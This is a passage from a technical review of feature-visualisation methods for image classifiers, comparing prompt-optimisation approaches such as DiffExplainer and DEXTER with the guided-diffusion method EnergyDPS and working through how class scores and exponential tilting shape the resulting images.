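The prompt gives researchers another thing to optimise. A text-to-image model first converts each word of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. DiffExplainer adjusts a few of these vectors directly and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. If $c$ stands for the vectors and $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ for the images that the model draws from them, the search looks for

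$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}[a(x)].$$

Zhou and colleagues ran DiffExplainer as a comparison, using a prompt made of the words "photo of" followed by five adjustable vectors. This is called a soft prompt because the vectors can take values that don't match any word, which gives the search more freedom but means the result can't be read as text. The gradient used to adjust the vectors has to pass back through the network under study, all the denoising steps and the text encoder.

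Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, replaced the soft prompt with real words. They use BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. One step of the search works as follows:

1. Start with a sentence such as "a picture of a ___". Longer versions contain several blanks.
2. Put an adjustable vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence. It influences which words BERT chooses, and it is the only thing the search changes.
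3. Choose a word for each blank with a Gumbel-softmax, which adds randomness to BERT's scores and picks the highest. It uses a smooth approximation of the choice when computing gradients, so the gradient can pass through.
4. Translate the words into the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder.
5. Generate an image, run it through the classifier, compute the loss and adjust the vector.

If $n$ is the response of the unit, the loss is

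$$\ell(n) = \begin{cases} -n & \text{for a hidden unit,} \\ -\log n & \text{for a class output, after the softmax.} \end{cases}$$

A hidden unit with an activation of 3 has a loss of −3, and a class with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. With several target units, DEXTER adds their losses.

This loss alone was not enough. Carnemolla and colleagues found that the gradient was so small by the time it reached the adjustable vector that the search sometimes didn't converge. They added an auxiliary term that acts on BERT directly:

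$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(n_k) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log s_{i, y_i}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of target units, $N$ is the number of blanks, and $s_{i, y_i}$ is the probability that BERT assigns to the word $y_i$ in blank $i$. The word $y_i$, which the paper calls a pseudo-label, is the one that has produced the lowest activation loss so far. It comes from BERT's vocabulary and is not an image class. The auxiliary term makes BERT more likely to choose it again.

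Because a single image can be unusually good by chance, DEXTER averages the losses of all the images generated for a word. Suppose the current pseudo-label is "terrace", with a class probability of 0.4 and so a loss of 0.92. The word "house" has come up once before, with a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 3.0. If "house" now gets a lucky image with a probability of 0.5, the new loss is 0.69, but the average is 1.84, so "terrace" remains the pseudo-label. A new word has no earlier losses to average, so one lucky image can still make it the pseudo-label.

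In one search on the "patio" class, the pseudo-labels began with unrelated words such as "head" and "book". They moved on to "tree", "window" and "house", then to "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". The search can end on the class name because its target was a class output, and words that raised that class's probability lowered the activation loss.

Zhou and colleagues cite DiffExplainer and DEXTER as methods that add a task objective, such as classification confidence, to an internal objective. DEXTER's published loss doesn't fit that description. For a hidden unit, neither of its two parts contains a class score. The loss uses class probability only when the class output is itself the unit under study.

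Carnemolla and colleagues tested the auxiliary term on 30 ImageNet classes by generating 100 images from each final prompt and counting how many the classifier assigned to the target class. With several blanks, an average of 75% of images were assigned to the target class with the auxiliary term and 12% without it. With one blank, the averages were 44% and 24%. Using the class name as the prompt gave 65%, so for class outputs much of the result can be achieved without any search.

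They also applied DEXTER to hidden units in the last layer before the class outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using one-word prompts. For the "dog sled" class, none of the five most important units represented a sled. DEXTER is designed to produce findings like this, which help people check what a classifier relies on. The full system also captions its images and has a language model write a report on possible biases.

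### Guiding the denoising steps

EnergyDPS, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in May 2026, does without a prompt. It uses the unit's activation to adjust each denoising step. The name combines "energy", their term for the activation when it guides the sampler, with diffusion posterior sampling, an existing technique for guiding a diffusion model. Starting from pure noise $x_N$, it repeats these operations for $i = N, \dots, 1$:

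1. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ from the noisy image $x_i$.
2. Take the ordinary denoising step, which mixes $x_i$ with $\hat{x}_0$ and adds fresh noise. Call the result $x'_{i-1}$.
3. Run $\hat{x}_0$ through the network under study and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to $x_i$.
4. Add this gradient to the step:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i \, \beta \, \nabla_{x_i} a(\hat{x}_0).$$

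Here $\zeta_i$ is a step size and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. The activation is computed on the estimated clean image because the network under study was trained on clean images, so its response to heavy noise would mean little.

For the two-pixel unit, suppose each pixel of a clean image follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate of the clean image is then $\hat{x}_0 = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\, x_i$, and the gradient of the activation is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,(2, -1)$. Near the start, when $\bar\alpha_i = 0.01$, the gradient is $(0.2, -0.1)$, because the noisy image contains little information about the final one. When $\bar\alpha_i$ reaches 0.64, it is $(1.6, -0.8)$. The unit therefore has more influence as the picture becomes clearer, even before the gradient is scaled by the step sizes $\zeta_i$.

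EnergyDPS aims to draw images in proportion to $p(x)e^{\beta a(x)}$, which favours realistic images that activate the unit. Zhou and colleagues prove that a guided sampler can do this exactly if it applies a correction at every noise level, but this correction normally can't be computed. It depends on how strongly all the possible clean images behind $x_i$ would activate the unit, whereas EnergyDPS uses the activation of a single estimate of the clean image. Both approaches give the same gradient in the two-pixel example because the unit's response is linear. In a deep network they can differ, since a blurry average of several images may not activate a unit the way the separate images do.

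Zhou and colleagues visualise features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on DINOv3, an image model that learned without labels. Each feature responds at 256 positions. They combine these responses into one number by adding 0.3 times the highest response to 0.7 times the average positive response, partly to discourage repeated textures. They also switch off the guidance towards higher activation whenever the activation exceeds a set level. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

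### What a prompt can express

Zhou and colleagues dropped the prompt because they think it can express only part of what hidden units detect, a limitation they call the prompt information bottleneck. Class outputs usually correspond to words, but a hidden unit may respond to a particular curve or mesh, or to a mixture of things with no common name.

They state it with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let $p$ be the distribution of images that the diffusion model draws without guidance. Let $q^*$ be the closest distribution to $p$ that reaches a chosen average activation. Then any distribution $q$ that a prompt can produce, and that also reaches this activation, satisfies

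$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \ge \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*).$$

Suppose a generator with distribution $p$ draws zebras, striped shirts, plain horses and plain shirts equally often, and a unit has an activation of 1 for anything striped and 0 otherwise. The distribution closest to $p$ with an average activation of 1 is half zebras and half striped shirts, and its divergence from $p$ is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the language has a word for zebras but none for stripes, the prompt "zebra" also reaches an activation of 1, but its divergence from $p$ is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The extra 0.69 is the divergence between "only zebras" and the half-and-half mixture. A viewer who sees only zebras will probably conclude that the unit detects zebras.

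The theorem is correct, but it applies to any restricted set of distributions and doesn't establish how restrictive real prompts are. If some prompt produces $q^*$, there is no extra penalty. The size of the bottleneck has to be measured experimentally.

Zhou and colleagues report one experiment with DEXTER, in which its best image reached an activation of 1.4 on a transcoder feature, while other methods reached about 15. They describe the search as unstable and take the failure as consistent with a bottleneck. But the search may have missed a suitable prompt, and Carnemolla and colleagues' own test of the auxiliary term showed that the search is fragile. The experiment also covered only one feature and was run by the developers of a competing method.

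The DiffExplainer results are harder to explain as a failed search, because DiffExplainer's images averaged an activation of 15.3 on 100 random features, close to the 16.2 of EnergyDPS. Soft prompts can therefore excite these features. Zhou and colleagues object that the images often show something different from the photographs and MACO images that excite the same feature, as in the zebra example. However, some of the mismatch could come from the different generators. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, which learned from captioned images on the web, while EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the source of the comparison photographs. Running EnergyDPS and a prompt search on the same diffusion model would separate the effect of the generator from that of the search method.

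Carnemolla and colleagues can also answer that they did visualise hidden units, in the layer just before the class outputs, where units are more likely to correspond to objects or settings that have names. Zhou and colleagues' main tests used an intermediate layer of a network that never learned classes. A method could easily work in the first case and fail in the second. If the goal is to tell people in words what a classifier relies on, a restriction to words is also part of the design.

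### Separating the generator from the classifier

The MACO and VITAL papers object more broadly that when a generator draws the picture, one cannot tell what comes from the classifier and what comes from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same problem about their own methods, and warn that a more powerful image prior may be more likely to produce misleading pictures.

Even a very small generator can produce a misleading image. Suppose it takes one number $h$ and always draws two equal pixels, $(h, h)$. For the unit $a = 2x_1 - x_2$, the activation of this image is $2h - h = h$, so the search makes both pixels bright. The unit responds more when the second pixel is dark, but the generator can't draw a bright pixel next to a dark one. Checking the activation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it does rise as $h$ increases.

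Generators trained on photographs learn which things appear together, so ears usually come with heads and birds often come with branches. One of the original arguments for using synthetic images instead of retrieved photographs was that they could separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. These generators put the accompanying things back. This problem may well grow as generators get better at producing whole, believable scenes.

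EnergyDPS doesn't use a prompt, but it still has this problem. The diffusion model still generates the image, and the gradient of the activation passes through that model to reach $x_i$, so the model also affects the gradient's direction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the images depend on the chosen diffusion model, and one trained only on faces gave worse results. They also warn that a preference for natural images can hide evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural.

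Two results make it less likely that the generator determines the whole picture. Nguyen and colleagues report that their generator could also produce blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured images, and Carnemolla and colleagues report that DEXTER recovered when they started it from a misleading word. These results don't show which parts of a particular picture are due to the unit.

Tests on real photographs can help show whether a feature of a generated image comes from the generator or from the network being studied. Nguyen and colleagues describe using DGN-AM on an image-captioning network to search for images that would produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images contained branches but no birds. Because this might have come from the generator, the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and found that the network still reported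 a bird.

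## Where class information can enter the objective

Image generators can add class information to a picture unintentionally, because they have learned which things appear together. Researchers also use classes deliberately. When they study a class output, the class is the subject of the picture. When they study a hidden unit, they may also reward its image for resembling a class. They may also use a class only to choose which hidden units to visualise, without rewarding the images for resembling that class.

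### When the unit is a class output

When the unit is a class output, its score is already $a(x)$ and the search needs no class term. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only this score from the classifier, so it works even when the weights and gradients are private. It generates an image from a prompt with a text-to-image model, runs the image through the classifier and reads the target class's score. It then revises the prompt, using a record of the best-scoring prompts so far, and repeats.

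Researchers still have to choose between the logit and the probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j.$$

The gradient of the target class's log softmax probability is the gradient of the target logit minus the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by class probability.

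The earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.665. If the image changes so that the other two logits fall to −2 and −3, the probability rises to 0.976, although the target logit is still 2. Raising the target logit from 2 to 5 and leaving the others unchanged would give the same probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

At the starting point, the gradient works out as

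$$0.335\,\nabla z_1 - 0.245\,\nabla z_2 - 0.090\,\nabla z_3.$$

The coefficient on the target logit always equals the other coefficients combined. The objective therefore gives as much weight to lowering the other logits as to raising the target, and which of these the search mainly does depends on which logits are easier to move by changing the image.

This matters most when two classes look alike, as with the hartebeest and impala outputs in the previous section. Let $s$ measure features that the two antelopes share, such as horns and a tan coat, and let $d$ measure features that tell them apart. Suppose the hartebeest logit is $3s + d$ and the impala logit is $3s - d$. The gradient of the hartebeest logit with respect to $(s, d)$ is $(3, 1)$, so a search on the logit adds all the evidence for a hartebeest, most of which is shared with the impala. If the two classes are equally likely and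 the others are negligible, the gradient of the log-probability is half the difference between $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, which is $(0, 1)$, so a search on the log-probability adds only the features that separate a hartebeest from an impala.

Maximising one logit can add patterns to the image that don't affect the network's decisions. This happens when a pattern raises all the logits equally, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

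### Why researchers mostly preferred logits

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximised a class's logit rather than its probability, because a search can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less clear.

Olah and colleagues express the same preference in *Feature Visualization* but are less sure of the reason. They call Simonyan's account the standard explanation and suggest, as an alternative, that optimising through the softmax may simply be harder. If so, the probability could be a good objective that the optimiser fails to maximise.

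Taking the logarithm of the class probability avoids the tiny gradients that small probabilities produce. However, Olah and colleagues found that an equivalent logarithmic form did no better than the raw probability. If optimisation is the problem, tiny gradients at the start are probably not the only cause.

Taking the logarithm also doesn't stop the gradient from shrinking late in the search. The coefficient on the target logit is $1 - p_c$, which falls from 0.335 to 0.024 as the probability in the example rises from 0.665 to 0.976. Unless the optimiser rescales its steps, a search on the log-probability almost stops once $p_c$ is close to 1, while a search on the logit keeps adding evidence for the class. This could explain why logit images look richer, whichever account of the early stages is right. Both groups reported impressions of image quality, which can't settle the question.

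Whatever the cause, Olah and colleagues note that a strong generative model fixes the problem, and that optimising the probability can then be very principled. For class outputs, DiffExplainer and DEXTER both minimise $-\log p_c$ and rely on a diffusion model for realism.

### High scores without a picture of the class

A high class probability doesn't guarantee a recognisable image. The example in section two from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* used gradients, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's main experiments used evolution. They made random changes to a population of images and kept any change that raised the score for a class. One version built images from smooth mathematical functions, which favour regular patterns. After 5,000 rounds, the classifier's median confidence in this version's images for the ImageNet classes was about 88%, but people could not recognise most of them.

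Many of these fooling images made some sense once a viewer knew the label, because they contained a colour or texture typical of the class. The search only had to produce features that distinguished the class from the others, not the whole object. Many images also repeated the same motif, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence.

Adding a class score to the objective for a hidden unit won't by itself make the image readable, so it is a poor substitute for an image prior. If the image does become clearer, much of the improvement comes from the prior or the generator.

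Even a realistic image with a high class score may not show the class. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) applied its soft-prompt method to class outputs of CaffeNet. The "bee" output produced flowers, the "flagpole" output produced the US flag, and the "dog sled" output produced dogs, snow and trees with no sled. DGN-AM, the older generator method, produced bees for "bee". Pennisi and colleagues consider this a fault, because DGN-AM's generator may keep producing the named object and so hide that the classifier relies on something else.

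They also acknowledge that their search is unstable and sometimes gets stuck, depending on the random start, so an image of flowers doesn't prove that the classifier relies on flowers. The 30 classes on which Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER provide better evidence. These classes come from Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people labelled the five most important hidden units for each class as "core" if they respond to the object itself, or "spurious" if they respond to something that merely accompanies it. All five units are core in 15 of the classes and spurious in the other 15.

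When the prompt was just the class name, the classifier assigned 86% of the images to the right class in the core group, but only 43% in the spurious group. With DEXTER's optimised prompts, these figures were 88% and 63%. For many classes whose main units respond to the object's surroundings, showing the named object seems not to be enough to get the right classification. Some of the gap could also arise because the spurious group includes names that a text-to-image model could easily misread, such as "space bar" and "horizontal bar".

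### Adding a class score for a hidden unit

Without the image prior, the objective for a hidden unit is $a(x) + \eta f_c(x)$. If $f_c$ is the log-probability of the class and $\eta = 1$, raising the unit's activation by 1 increases the objective as much as multiplying the class probability by $e$, or about 2.7. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.9 adds 6.8 to the objective, which is large for a unit whose activation never exceeds 2 but small for one whose activation routinely reaches 50. The same $\eta$ can therefore strongly affect the picture of one unit and barely affect the picture of another.

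The effect of the class objective also depends on whether the class score is a log-probability or a logit. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so once the classifier is confident, the search gains little by increasing it further. A logit has no such limit, so the search can keep increasing it even when this lowers the unit's activation.

### A score from the classifier under study

The simplest source of $f_c$ is the classifier that contains the unit. In many networks the last hidden layer feeds straight into the logits:

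$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k.$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ in that layer, $w_{ck}$ is the unit's weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant.

Suppose the layer has two units, with weights of 0.5 and 2 for the class, and a researcher wants to visualise the first. Adding the logit with $\eta = 1$ turns the objective from $a_1$ into

$$a_1 + (0.5\,a_1 + 2\,a_2) = 1.5\,a_1 + 2\,a_2,$$

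apart from the constant. The search now gains more from activating the second unit than the first. This is still an accurate visualisation of something in the network, namely a direction that mixes the two units. It misleads only when someone labels the picture "unit 1".

For units in earlier layers, or when $f_c$ is a log-probability, the mixture changes with the image, so no single direction describes it. But the network under study still computes the entire score. Everything the class term adds to the picture is something this classifier uses as evidence for the class, though not necessarily through the unit in question.

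### A score from another model

A class score can also come from a different network. In their experiment on adding task scores, Zhou and colleagues use CLIP's score for how well an image matches a prompt as the class term, because DINOv3, the network they study, has no class outputs.

A class term from an outside model such as CLIP can reward things that the network under study doesn't respond to, because the term's gradient runs only through the outside model. If the network has never learned to tell a bee from a wasp, CLIP can still pull the image towards a bee, and a viewer might conclude that the network recognises bees. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* shows that optimising an image against CLIP can produce a recognisable picture with no hidden unit in the objective. If $\eta$ is large enough, the class term could supply most of the picture.

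A class name in a generator's prompt has a similar effect, even when the written objective contains no class term. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p(x) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c).$$

The left side measures how typical an image is among the generator's images of class $c$. The last term on the right doesn't depend on the image, so replacing a general prior with a class-specific one is the same as keeping the general prior and adding a class score with a weight of 1. This score comes from the generator's own model of the class. Text-to-image models usually exaggerate the influence of the prompt, which acts like a weight above 1. VITAL brings in class information in a comparable way, by using photographs of a chosen class.

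DiffExplainer and DEXTER start from neutral text, so the class enters this way only if the researcher writes it into the fixed part of the prompt. Pennisi and colleagues use the fixed part for other purposes, such as starting it with "A texture of" to see which textures raise a class score.

*DiG-IN* (2023) steers a diffusion model directly rather than searching for a prompt, because finding a prompt that describes what a neuron responds to is as hard as the original problem. It uses classifiers' outputs as guidance to find images on which classifiers disagree, or to alter an image so that a classifier changes its decision. To understand a neuron, it uses that neuron's activation instead, so the framework supports class guidance without adding it to every picture of a neuron.

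### A score from a probe

Class information can also come from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of one of the network's layers. They supply their own labels, so the class need not be one that the network was trained to recognise.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in CLIP. Some of these neurons respond to photographs, drawings and written words that all relate to one subject. A single image can't show this range, so they chose themes such as faces, text and architecture, and trained a linear probe for each theme to tell its images from ordinary ones. They then used the probes to make a separate picture of a neuron for each theme, a technique they call faceted feature visualisation.

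Let $g(x)$ be the activations at the probe's layer, let $F$ be the part of the network that turns them into the neuron's response, and let $w$ be the probe's weights. The search maximises

$$J(x) = F(g(x)) + w^\top \big( g(x) \odot \nabla F(g(x)) \big).$$

The first term is the neuron's activation. The second, the class term, is unusual because it contains the gradient of the neuron's response.

Suppose, for example, that the probe's layer has three channels, for eyes, skin tone and lettering, each with an activation of 1. The face probe gives them weights of 2, 1 and 0. The neuron responds to eyes and lettering but not to skin tone, so $\nabla F$ is $(1, 0, 1)$. An ordinary probe score, $w^\top g(x)$, would be $2 + 1 + 0 = 3$. With the gradient included, the class term is $2 + 0 + 0 = 2$, because the gradient for skin tone is 0. The class term therefore doesn't increase when the search adds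 face features that the neuron doesn't respond to.

If $F$ is linear with weights $v_i$, the whole objective simplifies to

$$J(x) = \sum_i (1 + w_i)\, v_i\, g_i(x).$$

The neuron's weights of 1, 0 and 1 become 3, 0 and 1. The picture shifts towards eyes, but the weight on skin tone stays at 0. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, so skin tone is excluded only approximately. Goh and colleagues also tried the ordinary probe score and got much worse images. They suggest that the gradient filters the class score for the parts relevant to the neuron.

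This makes the class term much less intrusive than a CLIP score, but it still biases the picture. The face picture shows which face-like images excite the neuron, assuming some do. The search will return a picture even for a neuron that hardly responds to faces. Detecting this requires comparing the neuron's activation on its face picture with its activation on a picture made without a theme.

### Using the class to choose what to visualise

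Class information can determine which units are visualised without entering the objective or changing any unit's image. For example, Salient ImageNet lists the five hidden units that matter most to each class, and a researcher can then visualise each unit by maximising its activation alone.

*From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to the choice of example photographs. Like VITAL, Concept Relevance Propagation calculates relevance backwards through the layers, but it starts from a class output, which gives each hidden unit's contribution to the prediction. To explain a unit, it then collects the photographs in which that unit contributed most, instead of those that activated it most.

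The two rankings can differ considerably. Suppose a unit detects snow. On a photograph of an empty ski slope, its activation is 10, but it adds only 0.5 to the score of the predicted class because most of that score comes from other units. On a photograph of huskies pulling a sled, its activation is 6 and it adds 4 to the score. The ski slope therefore ranks first by activation but second by relevance.

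The argument for using relevance is that a unit's activation affects a decision only through later layers. Two networks could contain the same snow unit, but its activation could strongly raise the "dog sled" score in one and have no effect on it in the other. Activation maximisation would produce the same picture for both, so the picture can't show how the networks differ.

Two papers from December 2025 build on this reasoning. *SALVE* visualises sparse autoencoder features and edits the network's weights to strengthen or suppress those features. It then estimates how far a feature must be suppressed before the classifier stops predicting the class that relies on it. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* visualises the neurons that contributed to a particular decision, so that the resulting text describes what drove the decision rather than everything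 visible in the image.

This is a good argument for bringing in the class when asking what a unit is used for, but a weaker one when asking what it detects, because ranking by relevance could easily make the unit in the snow example look like a husky detector. Answering both questions would require both sets of images.

Bias from selection is easier to check than bias from a class term. The photographs are real and the synthetic images come from an unchanged objective, so selection can only bias which images or units people see. Others can check for this by looking at the ones that were left out. A class term changes the image itself, and viewers can't tell from the finished picture which parts it added.

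### Whether DiffExplainer and DEXTER add a class objective

Zhou and colleagues accuse DiffExplainer and DEXTER of adding an external task objective. As the previous section noted, DEXTER's loss for a hidden unit contains no class score. DiffExplainer's basic objective for a hidden unit contains none either. But Pennisi and colleagues use a different objective when they look for spurious features:

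$$t^* = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid t)} \big[ -\log p_c(x) - a(x) \big],$$

where $t$ is the prompt and $p_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. Minimising this is the same as maximising the average of $a(x) + \log p_c(x)$, which is a class term with $\eta = 1$.

| Procedure | What the search maximises | Class score added? |
|---|---|---|
| DiffExplainer, hidden unit | $a$ | No |
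| DiffExplainer, spurious-feature search | $a + \log p_c$ | Yes, from the same classifier |
| DEXTER, hidden unit | $a$, plus a term for BERT's choice of words | No |
| DEXTER, hidden unit and class output together | $a + \log p_c$, plus the term for BERT | Yes, if the user selects both |

The last row is possible because DEXTER can target several units at once, and Carnemolla and colleagues allow these to include both hidden units and class outputs. They describe their own hidden-unit experiments as maximising the chosen features and mention no class output among the targets.

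The accusation is therefore correct for one of DiffExplainer's procedures and wrong as a description of either method's standard treatment of hidden units. Even where it is correct, "external" is misleading, because the score comes from the classifier under study. (These are the equations in the 2024 version of DiffExplainer. Zhou and colleagues cite the 2025 journal version, which could differ.)

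Their paper is inconsistent on this point. Its summary table gives the object of study for both methods as a task, such as classification, but its later formula for what they optimise contains only the unit's activation. The table also lists MACO and VITAL under "neuron with task", although MACO's objective for a hidden unit has no class term. The confusion probably arises because the DiffExplainer and DEXTER papers demonstrate their methods mainly on class outputs, where the class probability is itself the target.

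Pennisi and colleagues added the class score to the spurious-feature search to steer it towards the class being tested. They wanted to decide automatically whether a hidden unit that matters to a class is core or spurious. Their test generates ten images for the unit, uses a segmentation model to find the pixels that show the class's object, and calls the unit core if the object takes up enough of the image on average. A unit close to the output usually contributes to several classes, so without the class score its images might show an object from another class, which would make the test meaningless.

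This creates the problem that Zhou and colleagues have in mind. Suppose an image of snow alone gives the snow unit an activation of 5 and gives "dog sled" a probability of 0.3. The objective is $5 + \log 0.3 = 3.8$. Adding a sled leaves the activation at 5 but raises the probability to 0.9, which raises the objective to 4.9. The search will add the sled, the segmentation model will detect it, and the test may classify the unit as core even though it responds only to snow.

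Pennisi and colleagues reply that a truly spurious feature is enough by itself for the classifier to predict the class, so the class score does not lead the search to add the object. In the example, snow alone would already give a probability of 0.9, and adding a sled would not raise it. This argument holds for a unit that can produce the prediction by itself, but not for one that contributes only part of the evidence, which is probably the more common case.

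Their results leave both possibilities open. They compared the test with Salient ImageNet's human labels on 90 classes. For animals, agreement was above 80% both when a class's top five units were all core and when they were all spurious, and it was also high for inanimate objects. In classes with a mixture, it dropped to about 50%, which is chance level.

One would expect that pattern if the class term made all five images for a class look alike. The test would then classify all five units in roughly the same way, which can be right for every unit in a uniform class but must be wrong for some units in a mixed one. However, one of the paper's examples is evidence against this. "Marmot" is a mixed class, and the images for its two spurious units show rocks, while those for its three core units show the animal. Pennisi and colleagues attribute the drop to the human labels, which annotators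 based on heatmaps that often cover several things at once. Running the test on the same units with and without the class score would help distinguish these explanations.

DiffExplainer produced worse images for DINOv3 features than EnergyDPS did, but that comparison isn't evidence about the effect of a class term. DINOv3 has no class probabilities to add to the objective, and Zhou and colleagues describe no class term in their DiffExplainer runs.

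## What the mathematics implies when a class term is added

Published methods differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of a class term. In simple cases, though, we can calculate that effect exactly.

### Equal activation, different pictures

The two-pixel example in the first section showed that a class term can change the picture without changing the activation. A simpler version shows how large the change can be. Take a unit that responds only to the first pixel ($a = x_1$) and a class score that depends only on the second ($f = x_2$). With a weight of $w$ on the class score and the usual squared-length penalty, the search maximises

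$$x_1 + w\,x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

The gradient is $(1 - x_1,\ w - x_2)$, which is zero at $(1, w)$. The first pixel ends up at 1 for every $w$, so the unit's activation is the same with or without the class term.

Adding the class term changes the image. The cosine similarity between $(1, w)$, the image made with the class term, and $(1, 0)$, the image made without it, is $1/\sqrt{1 + w^2}$. This is 0.89 at $w = 0.5$, 0.71 at $w = 1$ and 0.32 at $w = 3$. At that last value, the second pixel is three times as bright as the first, even though it doesn't affect the unit's activation.

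This is an extreme case because the two scores depend on different pixels. If the class score is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, which also increases with the pixel the unit responds to, the maximum is at $(1 + 0.6w,\ 0.8w)$. At $w = 3$ this is $(2.8, 2.4)$. The cosine similarity with $(1, 0)$ is 0.76 instead of 0.32, and the activation rises to 2.8.

### Reweighting natural images

A single best image may be unlike most of the images that excite a unit, so Zhou and colleagues work with whole distributions of images. They start with the distribution of natural images, $p$, and look for the smallest change to it that raises the average activation to a chosen level $m$. They measure the size of the change by the KL divergence,

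$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

and minimise it over all distributions $q$ with $\mathbb{E}_q[a(x)] \ge m$. The solution is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{\beta a(x)}\right].$$

This operation, called exponential tilting, multiplies each image's natural probability by a factor that grows with the activation. Dividing by $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one again. If natural images already have an average activation of $m$ or more, then $\beta = 0$ and the distribution doesn't change. Otherwise, a higher target $m$ requires a larger $\beta$.

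For example, suppose there are seven equally likely images, four with an activation of 0, two with 1 and one with 2. The average activation is 0.57. To raise it to 1, we can set $e^\beta = 2$, so that each extra unit of activation doubles an image's weight. The three groups then have weights of 4, $2 \times 2$ and $1 \times 4$, so each has a third of the probability and the average is 1. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.15 nats. Other distributions with the same average diverge more from the original. Using only the images with an activation of 1 gives a divergence of 1.25 nats, and an even split between activations of 0 and 2 gives 0.56.

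To prove that nothing beats the tilt, take any distribution $\nu$ and any function $g$ for which $\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^g]$ is finite, and let $\nu_g$ be the tilted distribution proportional to $\nu e^g$. Writing out the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \nu_g) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \nu) - \mathbb{E}_q[g] + \log \mathbb{E}_\nu[e^g].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \nu) \ge \mathbb{E}_q[g] - \log \mathbb{E}_\nu[e^g],$$

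with equality only when $q = \nu_g$. This is the Gibbs variational principle. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) traces it to Gibbs's work on statistical physics, and *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives it under its other name, the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Setting $\nu = p$ and $g = \beta a$ shows that every distribution with an average activation of at least $m$ has a divergence from $p$ of at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. If $\beta$ is chosen so that $q_\beta$ has an average activation of exactly $m$, then $q_\beta$ reaches this minimum.

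The tilt can also be understood as a way of selecting batches of images. Suppose we draw a large batch at random from $p$ and keep it only if its average activation is at least $m$. A theorem in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) implies that, as the batches get larger, the distribution of any one image in the kept batches approaches $q_\beta$. In the seven-image world, large batches with an average activation of at least 1 would contain the three groups in nearly equal numbers.

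A more obvious way to require high activation is to set a cutoff for each image. In the seven-image world, keeping only the images with an activation of at least 1 gives an average of 1.33 and a KL divergence from $p$ of 0.85 nats. A tilt reaches the same average with a divergence of only 0.47 nats, because it makes weakly activating images rarer without excluding them. Zhou and colleagues prove that a tilt never diverges further from $p$ than a cutoff with the same average activation. They also point out that a cutoff is fragile, because if raising it slightly excludes any images that the lower cutoff allowed, the KL divergence from the lower-cutoff distribution to the higher-cutoff one is infinite.

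### Adding the class score

Now require the average class score to reach a level $r$ as well, so that $\mathbb{E}_q[a] \ge m$ and $\mathbb{E}_q[f] \ge r$. The same method gives

$$q_{\beta,\eta}(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x) + \eta f(x)}}{Z(\beta, \eta)},$$

where $\beta$ and $\eta$ are zero or positive and $Z(\beta, \eta)$ again makes the probabilities sum to one. If the images already meet one of the requirements comfortably, its weight is zero. In terms of batches, a batch now survives only if its average activation and its average class score are both high enough.

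This connects directly to the objective for a single image. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\beta$ gives, apart from a constant,

$$a(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x) + \frac{\eta}{\beta} f(x),$$

which has the same form as the objective $J(x)$ in the first section, with $-\log p(x)$ as the image prior. The image that maximises this objective is the most probable image in the tilted distribution.

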